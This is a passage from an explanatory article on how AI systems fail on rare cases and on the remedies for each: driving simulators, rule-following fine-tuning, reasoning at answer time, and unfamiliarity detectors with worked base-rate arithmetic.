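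Such an error can lead a system to prefer a dangerous action. The team recorded a van approaching a pedestrian dummy and used the models to choose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy had begun to cross, one of the older models led to braking at only 30% of the decision points, while the new model led to braking at all of them. The test included only six trials. The new model also braked too early at 10% of the decision points before the crossing, and it generated crashes for 8% of similar-looking clips that had ended safely.

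The opposite mistake is to generate dangerous scenes that could never occur. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that progress on implausible scenes may not reduce risk on real roads. Developers should therefore test a simulator on real rare events kept out of its training, even if they have only a few.

### Teaching an explicit procedure

When people know the correct procedure, they can give it to the model directly. Hu and colleagues did this after finding that models trained on written-out sums still failed on unfamiliar carries. In their method, rule-following fine-tuning, they put a short program for column addition in the prompt and train the model to quote the line it is applying and write down the updated values. For 59 + 13, the model quotes the instruction to add two digits and the carry, works out 9 + 3 + 0 = 12, records the 2 and carries the 1, then repeats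 this for the next column.

All the training sums had one to five digits. Trained with rules, GPT-3.5 needed only 100 examples to get over 95% of 12-digit sums right, more than 40 percentage points better than with written working alone. Llama-2-7B needed far more examples and got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% for written working alone.

In the errors that Hu and colleagues examined, the models always chose the right rule but sometimes carried it out wrongly, for example by deleting two digits from a list instead of one. Even if the rate of slips per digit stayed constant, a model with 95% accuracy on 12-digit sums would have only about 81% accuracy on 50-digit sums, and the team found that slips became more common in longer sums.

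If a procedure is fully known, ordinary software can carry it out without the slips a learned model makes on rare cases. The model is then more useful for recognising which procedure a question needs. An explicit rule is a poor remedy for exceptions, because a model that follows the rule more consistently is also more likely to apply it where it doesn't hold.

### Reasoning before answering

A model may learn two facts separately and still fail to draw the conclusion that follows from them. For instance, it may learn that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, but fail to answer that dogs are warm-blooded. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, studied whether extra reasoning at answer time helps. They used invented names so that the model couldn't already know the answers.

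Researchers first fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents containing a set of facts. They then showed it a few examples of useful reasoning and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The model learned to write out relevant facts and combine them. On some questions about these facts, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its context.

The skill also carried over to a second set of facts, which had appeared only in the first step. The usual alternative is to write out the implications of the facts and add them to the training data. On the second set, for which the researchers had added no implications, this method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

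Reversed facts were much harder. The model learned descriptions of invented celebrities, always with the name first, and then had to give the name for a description. Without reasoning, it failed even with 16 attempts. With reasoning, it listed candidate names, recalled each person's description and checked for a match. This improved accuracy, but on a single attempt it remained low and well below that of a model with the facts in its context. The method fails if the model doesn't list the right name or recalls a description incorrectly.

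Real facts may be easier to reverse because some documents state them in the other direction. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed GPT-5's gap between forward and reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. Among facts that reasoning-trained models could not recall directly, reasoning recovered 40–65% of those the models had stored but only 5–20% of the rest. Developers can therefore use the passage test described earlier to choose a remedy, relying on reasoning when the model can complete the original passage and on retrieval when it can't.

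Reasoning takes time and can introduce new errors. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that writing down related facts helps a model reach the right one. Accuracy improved further when the researchers favoured lines of reasoning without invented facts, which suggests that a false intermediate fact can lead the model to a wrong answer.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases and declining to answer

Declining suits cases that the system can't handle but someone else can. The right time to decline depends on the cost of a mistake. In the scoring that Kang and colleagues used, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and declining scores 0. If p is the probability of being right, then:

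average score for answering = p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

Answering is worthwhile only if p is above 80%. If the penalty for a mistake were 99 points, p would have to be above 99%. But a system's estimate of p may be least reliable in the cases where it matters most.

Developers can add a separate detector that scores how unfamiliar each case is and flags those above a threshold. The score might be the distance to the nearest training case, the system's lack of confidence, or the disagreement among several answers. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar cases but also flags more familiar ones.

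Suppose one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar cases but wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 cases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are correct. The detector is good by the usual measures, but familiar cases are so common that the small share it flags by mistake makes up most of the alarms.

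Flagging unfamiliar cases can still be worthwhile. A reviewer who checks only the flagged cases looks at about 5% of the total and sees 90% of the unfamiliar ones. Among the unreviewed cases, only about one in 9,500 is unfamiliar. The reviewer makes about 57 checks for each unfamiliar case found. If a check takes two minutes, that is just under two hours of work, which is well worth it to prevent a missed melanoma but far too much to prevent a bad film recommendation. Each prevented error takes more checks than this, because the system would have answered some of the unfamiliar cases correctly and the reviewer will get some wrong.

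A detector like this is a bad idea if the alarm does harm, as when a car brakes sharply at every alarm. Reviewers may also stop taking alarms seriously when 98% are false. The radiologists who missed cancers in their normal work were in a similar position, since they rarely saw cancer there.

The same detector's alarms are right much more often where unfamiliar cases are more common. At a specialist clinic where one case in 20 is unfamiliar, 49% of its alarms would be right. Reducing false alarms also helps. If the detector flagged only 0.5% of familiar cases, 15% of its alarms would be right at the original rate of one unfamiliar case in 1,000.

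### Matching the remedy to the case

Exceptions are the hardest rare cases to match with a remedy. A stricter rule makes errors on them worse, and a detector may not flag them because they can look ordinary. The system first needs a record of whatever marks the exception, such as the second gene that blocks the effect of marker M, and then examples that include that feature. The table gives a suggested starting point for each kind of case.

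| Kind of rare case | Likely failure | Telling test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrequent, with close precedents | Common cases outweigh the precedents | Compare accuracy for kinds with few and many training cases | More rare cases, or more weight on them |
| Rarely mentioned fact | The model never stored the fact or can't recall it | Give the original passage up to the answer | Reasoning if the model completes it, retrieval if not |
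| New combination of familiar parts | An irrelevant feature or a missing step decides the answer | Keep the combination out of training | An explicit procedure if one is known, otherwise practice with written steps |
| Exception to a pattern | The system applies the usual pattern | Compare cases that differ only in what marks the exception | Record the marking feature and add examples |
| Dangerous event that engineers can model | The system has never practised the right response | Replay real events kept out of training | Simulated cases with correct responses |
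| Structurally new case | A confident answer with nothing to support it | Keep a whole kind of case out of training and check whether the system flags it | Decline and refer the case to a person |
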